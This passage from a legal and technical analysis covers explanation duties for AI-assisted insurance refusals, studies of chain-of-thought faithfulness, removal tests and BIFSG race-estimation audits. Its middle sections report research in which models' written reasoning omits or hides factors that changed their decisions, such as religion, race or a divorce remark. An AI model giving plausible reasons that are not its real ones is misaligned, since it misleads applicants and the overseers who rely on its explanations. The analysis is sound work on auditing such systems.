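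After an adverse decision, the notice should include "details about all information" on which the insurer based the decision, as quoted in Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024). It is unclear how much information this covers when a language model has read a forty-page file. If "based" covers everything the model processed, the insurer could comply by sending the applicant all forty pages, which would not explain the decision. If "based" has the meaning the Supreme Court gave it in *Safeco*, the insurer need only list information without which it would have decided differently.

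If the duty is read narrowly to cover only information that was necessary for the refusal, the insurer may have nothing to disclose. Suppose an applicant's missed prescriptions and civil judgment would each have led to refusal alone. Removing either one would not change the decision, so neither was necessary. A sensible reading would include both, because together they explain the refusal.

The letters' legal basis is also open to challenge, though Debevoise notes that courts have historically deferred somewhat to the department's interpretations. The 2019 letter relied on section 4224(a)(2) of New York's Insurance Law. Carlton Fields' *NY DFS Delivers an Icy Blast to Insurers Using External Data Sources* objected that the section gives a right to reasons only when an insurer refuses cover, limits it or charges a different rate, whereas the letter added "other adverse underwriting decisions".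 The department used that phrase to include applicants whom an insurer moves from fast algorithmic underwriting to a full medical review.

The invented applicant was refused, so this objection would not defeat the claim. However, the section requires reasons for "such refusal", and the refusals it describes are those based on disability, impairment or disease. An insurer could argue that the section requires it to explain "doubtful adherence to treatment", which relates to an illness, but not "unstable circumstances". The department's letters do not draw that distinction.

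### Colorado's "meaningful action"

Under section 5(A)(7) of Regulation 10-1-1, the Colorado Division of Insurance requires life, auto and health benefit plan insurers to have a process for complaints and inquiries about external consumer data and the models that use them. If an insurer makes an adverse decision based on such data or models, the process must give the consumer the information "necessary to take meaningful action".

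The regulation does not define meaningful action. It could include correcting an error, changing a habit, appealing or applying to another insurer. Suppose an auto insurer charges a driver more because a phone app recorded hard braking. If the insurer tells her this, she can brake more gently or point out that her son was driving, but she can do neither if it tells her only that her "risk profile" changed. The invented applicant would need to know which court issued the judgment, because correcting the court's record may be the only lasting way to correct the data company's report.

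The duty is part of a process for complaints and inquiries, so an insurer could argue that it owes nothing to someone who never asks. Like the rest of the regulation, the duty also applies only where the insurer uses external consumer data.

### Why the stricter lending rule does not apply

Lenders have a clearer duty than insurers to give accurate reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons and identify the principal ones. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). Telling an applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

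A bank that refused the same 46-year-old a loan would therefore break the rule if it gave a reason that sounded plausible but played no part in the decision. The rule does not cover an insurer deciding whether to sell someone a life policy, because the Act applies to creditors and that is not a credit decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, observed in a note to its *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the lending act's requirements apply only to creditors, while the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice requirement also applies to insurers.

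That circular warned lenders using AI not to rely on the reasons printed on the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons did not reflect the actual decision. An earlier one, Circular 2022-03, dealt with lenders whose algorithms were too complex to explain easily. The agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents in the same notice without questioning the content of any of them. The CFPB said it no longer wanted to issue guidance and planned to review whether to reinstate some of the documents.

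Regulation B remained in force after the circulars were withdrawn. The CFPB amended it in April 2026, effective July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendment removed the disparate impact test, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programs. None of these changes concerns the duty to give reasons.

The CFPB may have issued new guidance since. Liput (2026) reported in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that Circular 2026-03, dated May 5, 2026, requires lenders using complex algorithms to give specific and accurate reasons. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools, and a single trade column is weak evidence that a federal circular exists. Liput's description also closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular. Even if the new circular is real, it applies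 to lenders, not insurers.

State law is also changing faster for lending than for insurance. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Colorado's general AI law still exempts insurers subject to the state's insurance discrimination statute.

### Four requirements for a stated reason

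The laws differ, but their requirements fall under four headings. A reason should be specific enough to name a fact or factor, accurate about what led to the decision, and complete enough to leave out nothing important. The consumer should also be able to trace the reason to a source and correct that source.

| Rule | Specific | Accurate about the cause | Complete enough | Traceable and correctable |
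|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No reasons required | Not required of the notice | Not required | Agency named, with a right to dispute its report |
| State laws based on #670 | Yes | Implied by "reasons for" the decision | Supporting items on request | Institutional sources named on request, with a right to seek correction |
| State credit-information laws | Yes, and vague labels barred | Implied by "primary influences" | Up to four factors | Through the federal notice |
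| #900, for denied claims | A reasonable explanation | Yes, expressly | Not defined | Not required |
| New York's letters | Yes | Implied by information on which the decision was "based" | All such information | Specific source named |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Enough for meaningful action | Not stated | Enough for meaningful action | Not stated |
| Regulation B, for lenders only | Yes | Yes, expressly | Principal reasons | Not required |

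A notice can be inaccurate in two ways. The fact it gives may be wrong, for example because the data company confused two people with the same name, or the fact may be right but have had no effect on the decision. The rights to see and dispute information help only with the first problem, because in the second the applicant will check the notice against the records and find that everything matches.

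A scoring formula makes the second problem fairly easy to solve. The hypothetical auto insurer with a base premium of $800 charged a young driver $864. Without the surcharge for drivers under 25, the price would have been $720, so the insurer can truthfully say that the driver's age added $144. A language model has no such surcharge to remove. It can write out reasons for recommending refusal, but those reasons are also generated text, and the model could have written them whether or not they were the real ones.

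### A better notice for the invented applicant

The invented applicant's insurer refused cover because of "unstable circumstances and doubtful adherence to treatment". A letter that only repeated those words would fail every rule that requires specific reasons. Neither phrase identifies the facts in the file it refers to. The letter would also name no source, so the applicant would not know whether to call the physician or the data company.

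Suppose the insurer investigates and concludes that two facts led to the refusal, a run of uncollected prescriptions and the civil judgment. It could write:

> We have declined your application for $500,000 of term life insurance for two reasons. First, your physician's notes, which we received from [clinic and address], record that you did not collect your blood-pressure medicine in March, April or May 2026. Second, a report from [data company, address and telephone number] lists a civil judgment against you for $4,200, issued by [court] in June 2024. If either of these had been missing from your file, we would have offered you a policy. An AI system read your file and recommended that we decline it, and an underwriter made the decision. The data company did not make this decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You can request a free copy of its report within 60 days and dispute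 anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. You can also ask us for copies of the information we used, and ask us to correct it. If you stopped the medicine on medical advice, you can send us a letter from your doctor and we will review your application.

The insurer would have to adapt this notice to its state and attach a summary of the applicant's rights, but the applicant now knows what to dispute and where. The notice also makes a weak reason easier to see. Many people would ask what a $4,200 judgment has to do with the risk of death, and the insurer would need mortality data to answer them. The rules on unfair discrimination, not the duty to explain, govern whether the reason is a good one.

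The sentence beginning "If either of these" is the hardest to justify. A language model could write the whole notice in seconds by picking two unfavorable facts from the file. Even if the dates, the amount and the addresses were all correct, the refusal could still have depended on the remark about divorce. The notice would satisfy a reader who checked only whether it was specific. Better writing would not fix this and might make it worse, because an applicant is less likely to question a precise, polite letter than a vague one.

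### Whether free text can comply

The best argument for free text is that no rule in the table prohibits it. State laws require specific reasons, and only some let insurers give them as reason codes. Free text can also be more useful than a code. An applicant learns far more from "You did not collect your blood-pressure medicine in March, April or May" than from "adverse medical history". Human underwriters have long explained refusals in their own words, and these laws do not require them to prove what they were thinking.

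An insurer can go further and argue that the model's reasons don't count. The statutes concern the insurer's reasons for refusing, and in the invented case a human underwriter made that decision. If the underwriter read the model's recommendation, checked the prescriptions and the judgment against the original records, and refused because of those two facts, then they are the insurer's reasons. The divorce's influence on the model would not matter, provided that the underwriter decided independently.

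This argument is strong when a human really reviews the decision. An underwriter who spends two minutes on the file and accepts nearly every recommendation has probably refused because the model recommended refusal, with the stated facts added afterwards. Even a careful underwriter may see only the facts in the model's summary. If no human reviews the decision, the argument fails, and the insurer needs other evidence that the stated facts changed the result. The model's own account is not enough, because research gives reason to doubt that such accounts are reliable.

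So free text can comply, in my reading of these laws as they stand, only when the insurer can connect it to the decision.

 Existing wording leaves open what that connection requires.

A court could settle part of this by deciding whether "specific reason or reasons" in a #670 statute means the facts that actually led to the refusal, or any true facts that would support it. Without waiting for a lawsuit, a state insurance department could adopt Regulation B's requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors actually considered, and New York's department could explain what "based" means when a model has read the whole file. The most useful guidance would specify the evidence an insurer must keep, such as the underwriter's own record of the decision or the results of rerunning the model on the file without the stated facts. Colorado's commissioner could also use the power over consumer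 notices that the legislature granted in May 2026.

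## Whether a model's written reasoning gives its real reasons

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reports the factors that changed its answer. An insurer tests it by rerunning the model on a file without one of the stated facts. Faithful reasoning can still give bad reasons. A model that refused applicants for being left-handed, and gave that as the reason, would be perfectly faithful. An explanation can also be unfaithful even if every statement in it is true, as may be true of the draft letter to the invented life insurance applicant.

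### How the reasons and the decision can come apart

A language model computes each new fragment of text from everything before it, including the whole file. If it writes "refuse" before its reasons, those reasons cannot have caused the recommendation. They are a likely continuation of a text that already contains a refusal. Written refusals of life insurance usually cite health or money, so the model's reasons probably will too, whatever caused the refusal.

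An insurer can ask the model to give its reasons before its recommendation, a technique known as chain of thought. The reasons can then influence the recommendation, but so can everything else in the file. In the invented case, the physician's remark about a divorce might make the model more likely to write "refuse" regardless of the reasons it has just given. The remark might also bias the reasons themselves, so that the model describes one cancelled appointment as "doubtful adherence to treatment" for this applicant and as a minor lapse for another.

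Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, give an example of such tilting in loan approval. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and the model rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning for the rejection, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In its reasoning for the approval, it concluded that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither text cited religion, and a loan officer who read only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

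Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model writes out its thinking, which the user may never see, and then its answer. An insurer drafting a notice would normally start from the answer.

### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can measure faithfulness without looking inside a model. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue added. If the answer changes to match the cue, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

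*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version of this test. The researchers choose open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, ignorance or a lucky guess is unlikely to be the reason. A second model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If the hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning acknowledges its influence in 80 of those, the score is 40 percent, because the 800 unchanged answers do not count.

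Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They planted cues, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, which changed models' answers but went unmentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation does not assure an insurer that it gives the real reasons. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than older models without reasoning training.

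Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 models with published weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in about 70 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent across models, and a model's number of parameters hardly predicted it. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75 percent, nearly twice its earlier result, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same texts differently raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 percent. An insurer therefore learns little from a vendor's faithfulness score unless the vendor also describes the test.

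Young's comparison of thinking and answers matters more for notices. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87 percent of the thinking texts but only 29 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same pattern in 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer. In 55 percent of these cases, the model mentioned the hint only in its thinking, and in 0.5 percent only in its answer. Keyword searches are crude, since a text can repeat a hint without relying on it, but a gap this large suggests that an insurer that keeps only the answer discards the more informative record.

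### Tests on decisions about people

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on hiring, which is closer to underwriting than exam questions with planted answers are. The models read resumes and recommended whether to interview each candidate. Karvonen and Marks changed only details that signal race or gender, such as the name, and told the models not to discriminate. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates for otherwise identical resumes differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates.

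They then searched the reasoning of three commercial models for signs of this, by keyword and by having GPT-4o read it, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in 63 cases where changing the demographic signal had reversed its decision. Its reasoning did not mention the signal in any of them. The instruction not to discriminate may have made such mentions less likely, but an insurer would probably include the same instruction.

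Karvonen and Marks chose which traits to test, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues automated that step by having a language model read some of the files and propose factors that might matter. Their software then added or removed each factor across hundreds or thousands of files and recorded which decisions changed. It reported a factor as hidden if its effect was statistically significant and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the changed decisions. They tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions.

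Every model had at least one hidden factor. Some were protected traits, but others were factors few people would have thought to test. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3 and 4 percentage points more often than informal ones. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the software detected 85 percent of them. The software can't find a factor unless a person or a model proposes it.

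The study also counted a factor as disclosed even if the reasoning mentioned it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed factors this way, describing applicants' demographics in loan files as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a sentence doesn't show that the trait had no effect on the decision, so an insurer would still have to change the trait and rerun the file to check.

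Newer models are better at giving their real reasons, but they are not reliable. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a smaller Claude model. Each model matched 100 invented clients to financial advisors and named the three client details that had most influenced its choice. The researchers then changed each of the 18 details in turn and measured how often the choice changed. Changing the detail a model named first altered its choice 73 percent of the time on average, so the explanations contained real information. But changing the most influential detail the model had not named altered the choice 70 percent of the time, more often than changing the second or third detail it had named.

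The 70 percent is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 15 scores, each based on three trials. Even so, a notice that gave the model's top three reasons would often have left out one that mattered more. More reasoning made such omissions less common. On a related measure, which keeps one detail and hides the rest, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger detail in 76 percent of cases with reasoning off and in 40 percent at the highest setting.

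### How far the results apply to insurance files

None of these studies used insurance files, so nobody can say how often an insurer's model gives the wrong reasons. The hint tests apply most directly where a file already contains an opinion on the decision, such as an agent's note saying "probably a decline" or the model's own earlier recommendation, included when the insurer resubmits the file. The models Young tested were least likely to acknowledge these kinds of hints, disclosing an expert's supposed view 54 percent of the time and a claim about their own previous answer 36 percent of the time.

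The hiring and loan tests resemble underwriting more closely, since a model reads a profile and recommends yes or no. They also suggest that the problem is limited, because the hidden factors in Arcuschin and colleagues' tests moved approval rates by at most six percentage points. Those factors therefore changed few decisions, presumably mostly close ones. An applicant with advanced heart failure will get the same recommendation whatever name is on the file. A stray remark could change the recommendation for someone like the invented applicant, whose medical evidence is ambiguous.

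A model can leave an ordinary medical fact out of its explanation, as well as a sensitive one, even when that fact strongly influenced its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested Claude on a medical exam question in which the patient's mental state on arrival influenced the answer about three times as much as any other fact, yet Claude's explanations never mentioned it. This example is only one question.

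The format of an insurance file may also make a model less likely to disclose its real reasons. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or in a document the model appeared to have retrieved. The information was either a plain summary or raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer the preference. When the answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to show this if the information came from a retrieved document, and less likely if the document was raw. Insurers' models usually receive physicians' notes and data company reports as raw, retrieved documents.

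Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between retrieved documents and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. The preferences concerned matters such as politics and ethics, so the effects may be larger or smaller in underwriting.

### The case for relying on written reasoning

Defenders of written reasoning can argue that human underwriters rationalize too. An underwriter who finds an applicant's life chaotic may refuse because of that impression and then look for a medical reason to write down. This is plausible, but direct evidence about insurance underwriters is scarce, and the closest evidence comes from mortgage lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of confidential federal data from 2018 to 2021, which found that lenders reported different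 reasons for refusing applicants of color than for refusing comparable white applicants. The lenders were also more likely to give applicants of color the reason "Other". These findings cast doubt on the reasons lenders gave, but they don't show why the lenders refused.

If the law accepts reasons from people who may be wrong about their own motives, that is a good argument against demanding perfect explanations from a model, but it doesn't justify skipping a quick test. An insurer can give a model the same file without the divorce remark, and do so fifty times in an afternoon. It can't run this test on a human underwriter, because she would remember the remark. The insurer can question her, and she may remember what worried her, whereas a model asked the next day for its reasons generates a new text. A model's bias can also affect more decisions than one underwriter's prejudices, because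 it affects every file the insurer gives the model.

A second argument is that insurance law requires the insurer's reasons, not an account of activity in a neural network. This is correct, but the experiments above used only files and answers. They tested whether the decision would have been different without a certain fact, which is similar to the test the Supreme Court applied to a credit report in *Safeco*.

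The best argument for written reasoning is that a text written at the time of the decision gives an examiner much more to check than a scoring model that produces only a number. An examiner can compare the text with the file and find an invented diagnosis, or search thousands of texts for the word "divorced". The text also gives some indication of what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations helped others predict their behavior, although about 7 percent of the explanations from the most advanced models misled every predictor.

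However, reading a model's reasoning is a weak way to find out what that reasoning omits. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, to detect answers that had been tailored to a preference. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it would rank them correctly a little over 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well improved this by at most two percentage points, and by no detectable amount when the preference came from a retrieved document. An examiner who reads that a model relied on marital status has found something important, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the model didn't rely on it.

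### Ways to produce reasons that an insurer can verify

The most secure approach is to have a fixed rule make the decision instead of the model. The model reads the physician's notes and fills in a field such as "blood-pressure prescriptions not collected in the past year: 3", with a page number. A rule written by the insurer then refuses applicants who meet stated conditions, and the reasons follow from the rule. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this idea to matching patients with clinical trials. It includes a proof that reversing the conditions its decision function marks as decisive also reverses the decision.

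Such a proof covers the rule but not the model's reading of the notes. If the model overlooks a line in which the physician told the patient to stop the medicine, the notice will state exactly why the rule refused the applicant but will still be wrong about her. The fields also have to be narrow, because a field called "adherence: good or poor" would leave the judgment to the model again. The insurer also loses any useful information in the notes that has no field.

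The insurer should also fill in the letter from the rule's output instead of asking a model to explain the result. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 models that explained refusals made under fixed rules, such as those for public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Either was enough for a refusal, but the model cited only the assets. The family could reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home.

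Among explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37 percent had this flaw. The strongest commercial models named enough facts in 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several reasons, but averaged only 84 percent when there were four or more reasons. When the researcher gave three smaller models every reason, they averaged 95 percent.

An insurer can make the model's reasons more consistent by requiring it to pick them from a fixed list of reason codes. When Pawar and colleagues repeatedly asked models for three reasons about the same case, the wording in a given position changed 93 percent of the time with free text and 24 percent of the time with fixed names. Part of that improvement comes only from removing synonyms. The models that left out influential details were already using fixed names, so a code does not show that the factor it names affected the decision. In the mortgage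 audit by Agarwal and colleagues, one model gave credit history as a reason for refusing applicants whose files contained none.

**A simpler model imitates the decisions.** The insurer could also record the language model's recommendations on thousands of files and fit a small formula that predicts them. If the formula gives heavy weight to civil judgments, the insurer has learned something about how its model generally decides. But high agreement can be misleading. If the language model refuses 10 percent of applicants, a formula that approves everyone agrees with it 90 percent of the time and explains none of the refusals. The formula also needs data in fields, so it will miss a remark about divorce unless someone has coded it. The remark's influence may instead appear as weight on something correlated with it, such as a recent change of address. The formula is therefore a poor source of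 reasons for an individual applicant's letter.

The insurer's remaining method is to take each stated fact out of the file and run the model again. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) built checks of this kind into a system that reviews alerts about possible money laundering. The system scored 0.76 for faithfulness when evidence was removed, compared with 0.57 for a system that only retrieved evidence. The changes it proposed reversed the decision 58% of the time, compared with 41% for the other system. The checks helped, but a large share of the proposed changes still failed to reverse the decision.

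### The removal check on the invented case

In its draft letter to the invented applicant, the insurer gave two reasons, the uncollected prescriptions and the civil judgment, and stated that without either one it would have offered a policy. To test this, the insurer keeps the model version, prompt and settings the same and runs each version of the file 50 times, because a single answer could be due to chance. The results below are invented.

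| Version of the file | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 46 |
| Prescriptions shown as collected | 19 |
| Civil judgment removed | 44 |
| Address history removed | 45 |
| Divorce remark removed | 22 |
| Prescriptions shown as collected, judgment removed | 17 |
| Prescriptions shown as collected, divorce remark removed | 4 |

The prescriptions mattered, because the model would probably have recommended a policy if they had been collected. The judgment made almost no difference, since chance could easily account for a fall from 46 to 44. The letter's claim about the judgment's role in the decision is therefore false, even though the judgment is real and the letter describes it accurately. An applicant could spend months getting the judgment set aside, and this would barely improve their chances of getting a policy.

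The divorce remark mattered nearly as much as the prescriptions, but the letter does not mention it. Adding it would not be enough, since the NAIC's model act on unfair trade practices forbids refusals because of marital status, and in a state with that clause the refusal itself may be unlawful. The insurer found this only because it removed a fact that the model had not cited. If it had tested only the two stated reasons, it would have dropped the judgment and sent a letter that was still misleading.

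Removing facts one at a time can also miss real reasons. If the prescriptions and the judgment were each enough for a refusal, removing only one would not change the decision, so neither would seem to matter. To see the effect of each, the insurer would have to remove both, then put each back separately. Such overlaps may be common. In six of the seven sets of rules that Arunkumar V studied, when a refusal had several independent reasons, fixing one almost never reversed the refusal.

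Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A file with 40 separate facts contains 780 pairs, and testing each pair 50 times would take 39,000 runs for one applicant. The insurer has to choose which combinations to try, so it may miss one that matters.

How the insurer removes a fact can also change the result. If it deletes the prescription records, the model may treat the gap as suspicious, so the table shows the prescriptions as collected instead. Pawar and colleagues compared the two approaches for the detail a model named first. Replacing the detail with a contrasting value changed the model's choice 62 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for blanking it out. Even if the insurer deletes the physician's remark about a divorce, a change of surname elsewhere in the file might still suggest it.

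Even a complete check would test only the model. If an underwriter makes the final decision after reading the model's recommendation, the table shows what influenced the recommendation but not how much weight the underwriter gave it. The table also does not show that uncollected prescriptions justify a refusal.

### Evidence that would justify using the text in a notice

An insurer that wants to put a model's written reasons in a notice has to support two claims: that the stated facts are true and that they account for the refusal. To support the first, a person should compare each fact with the original record and note the page. This routine check catches invented facts.

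To check how often a model's stated reasons are its real ones, the insurer could start with past cases. It might take 500 refusals, rerun the model on each with the stated facts removed, separately and together, and count how often the recommendation changes. It should also count how often removing an unstated fact has as much effect. The facts it removes should always include the name, address, marital status and any opinions in the notes, whether or not the model's text mentions them. No insurance law sets a pass mark for this test. At an error rate of 5 percent, an insurer that refuses 10,000 people a year would send 500 of them the wrong reasons.

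Past results are therefore not enough for an individual letter, so the insurer should also run the check on each refusal before writing to the applicant. The table above took 350 runs, and only refusals and other adverse actions need them. The insurer should keep the altered files, the results and, if the vendor supplies it, the model's thinking. It should also repeat the tests on past cases whenever the vendor changes the model.

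If an underwriter makes the decision, the insurer needs evidence about the underwriter rather than the model. The best evidence is a note of her reasons that she wrote from the original records before seeing the model's recommendation. Without one, the insurer should assume that the recommendation influenced her and test it.

When a stated reason fails the check, the insurer should have an underwriter who has not seen the file make a new decision, and write the notice from that decision. In the invented case, the underwriter would receive the records without the divorce remark or the model's recommendation. The insurer should not simply substitute a reason that passes, because a letter that cited only the prescriptions would be accurate about them but would conceal the remark.

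## Testing decisions statistically by estimated race

To find out whether it refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar risks, an insurer has to compare many decisions by race. Insurers generally don't record applicants' race, but they can estimate it from names and addresses. Rerunning one file can show that a remark about a divorce changed a recommendation, but not whether refusal rates differ by race.

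### How BIFSG estimates race

The usual method is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). For each racial group, it multiplies three numbers from published data: the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, the share of the group with the applicant's first name, and the share of the group that lives in the applicant's area. It then divides each product by the total for all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent. With r for the group, s for the surname, f for the first name and g for the area:

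P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ (sum of the same product over all groups)

The figures below are invented and leave out all but two groups.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People with her surname who belong to the group | 40% | 60% |
| Members of the group with her first name | 2 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
| Members of the group who live in her area | 3 per 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 |
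| Relative product | 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Estimated probability | 80% | 20% |

Based on her surname alone, she is probably white. Adding her address raises the probability that she is Black to 67 percent, and adding her first name raises it to 80 percent. The multiplication is valid only if names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group. This isn't quite true, because relatives with the same surname often live near each other.

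An analyst can then label her Black, her most likely group, or count her as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. Even if the probabilities are accurate, one in five people with her result is white, and labeling puts all of them in the wrong group.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) measured these errors on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. BIFSG labeled 91 percent of white voters correctly, but only 65 percent of Black voters, and it labeled another 32 percent of Black voters white. Of the people it labeled Black, 74 percent were Black, and the paper gives this figure as the accuracy for Black voters. An insurer that quotes only this figure would hide how many Black applicants its test puts in the white group.

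### The steps in Colorado's 2023 draft

In *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted BIFSG-based tests for life insurers. The Division never adopted them and, as ResourcePro reported, has waived the duty to describe such tests until it adopts some. The draft is still worth following step by step because it gives exact methods and thresholds.

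An insurer that uses external consumer data would estimate the race of everyone who had applied since it began using the data, using four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white. It would then compare approvals across these groups using logistic regression, a statistical method that relates a yes-or-no outcome to several variables at once. The regression may control for policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays on death), age, gender and tobacco use, but the list of permitted controls does not include health history.

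If a group's approval rate differs from the rate for white applicants with a p-value below 0.05, the insurer checks the size of the gap. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal.) The insurer tests individual variables if the gap is five percentage points or more, and otherwise ends the approval test.

Suppose an insurer approves 82 percent of 5,000 applicants labeled white and 75 percent of 1,000 labeled Black. The gap is seven points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between samples of this size, is

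√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 5,000 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points.

The seven-point gap exceeds the threshold and is almost five times its standard error, so the p-value is far below 0.05. These two results trigger further testing. However, the calculation doesn't control for other variables. If the applicants labeled Black were older on average, controlling for age might reduce the gap to four points, and the testing would stop.

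The draft compares the estimated gap with the threshold without accounting for uncertainty in the estimate. In this example, the true gap could plausibly be between about four and ten points, so it might be below the five-point threshold.

For people who get a policy, the insurer compares the premium per $1,000 of face amount, using linear regression and the same optional controls. It first checks for a statistically significant difference from white policyholders. It then checks whether the group's rate is at least 5 percent above the average for all policies. That average includes the group itself, so the larger the group, the smaller its measured gap. Suppose white policyholders pay $1.90 per $1,000, another group pays $2.08, and each group holds half the policies. The second group pays 9.5 percent more than white policyholders but only 4.5 percent more than the overall average of $1.99,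 so the insurer passes.

An insurer over either threshold must look for the variables responsible. It runs one regression of its decisions on all its variables, traditional and external, and a second that adds estimated race. If the coefficient of any external variable differs between the two regressions, that variable and the model that uses it count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft. The insurer must then fix the problem immediately and test whether the fix worked.

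In the invented life insurance case, the insurer could fail this step for using the civil judgment, which the draft lists as external data, but not for using prescription history, which the draft treats as a traditional factor.

The insurer would also report the name and version of each model it tested, but the draft doesn't ask for a language model's prompt.

### How errors in estimated race change the gap

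When BIFSG puts white applicants in the Black group and Black applicants in the white group, the two groups become more alike. If the errors are unrelated to the insurer's decisions, the measured gap between them shrinks.

Suppose the true approval rates are 82 percent for white applicants and 75 percent for Black applicants, and BIFSG makes the same errors as in North Carolina. Among applicants in these two groups, about 77 percent of those it labels Black are Black, and about 11 percent of those it labels white are Black. The measured approval rates are then 76.6 percent for the group labeled Black and 81.2 percent for the group labeled white, a gap of 4.6 points instead of seven. Under Colorado's draft, the testing would stop. A regulator who chooses a five-point threshold for estimated race therefore allows a true gap of seven points or more.

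Errors can also make a gap look larger. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average auto premiums by ZIP code, age and gender for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The average premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters when race was self-reported. Mislabeling alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but it was $3.42 when race was estimated with BIFSG. For Asian and Hispanic voters, BIFSG understated the gap.

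This happened because the errors depended on where people lived. BIFSG tends to assign people the most common race in their area, and in these data premiums also depend partly on the area. A white voter in a mostly Black ZIP code with high premiums is likely to be labeled Black, which raises the average premium for people labeled Black. BIFSG still overstated the Black-white gap after controlling for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment. The gap was $2.27 by BIFSG and $1.74 by self-reported race.

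BIFSG is hard to apply to auto premiums that vary by ZIP code. A life insurer that decides mainly on medical evidence may get less distorted results, but a language model that reads the applicant's address could cause the same problem. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) rightly warns that BIFSG introduces a significant error rate, though the error can either overstate or understate a disparity. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as diagnostic rather than definitive. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the comparison without showing the insurer that data.

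### Two regression tests and the legal ideas behind them

Colorado's draft combines two tests without naming them. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) identifies the comparison of approvals and premiums as a test of conditional demographic parity and the follow-up as a test for proxy discrimination.

Conditional demographic parity requires the average outcome to be the same for two groups once legitimate risk factors are equal. With P for the price, X for the legitimate factors and A for the group:

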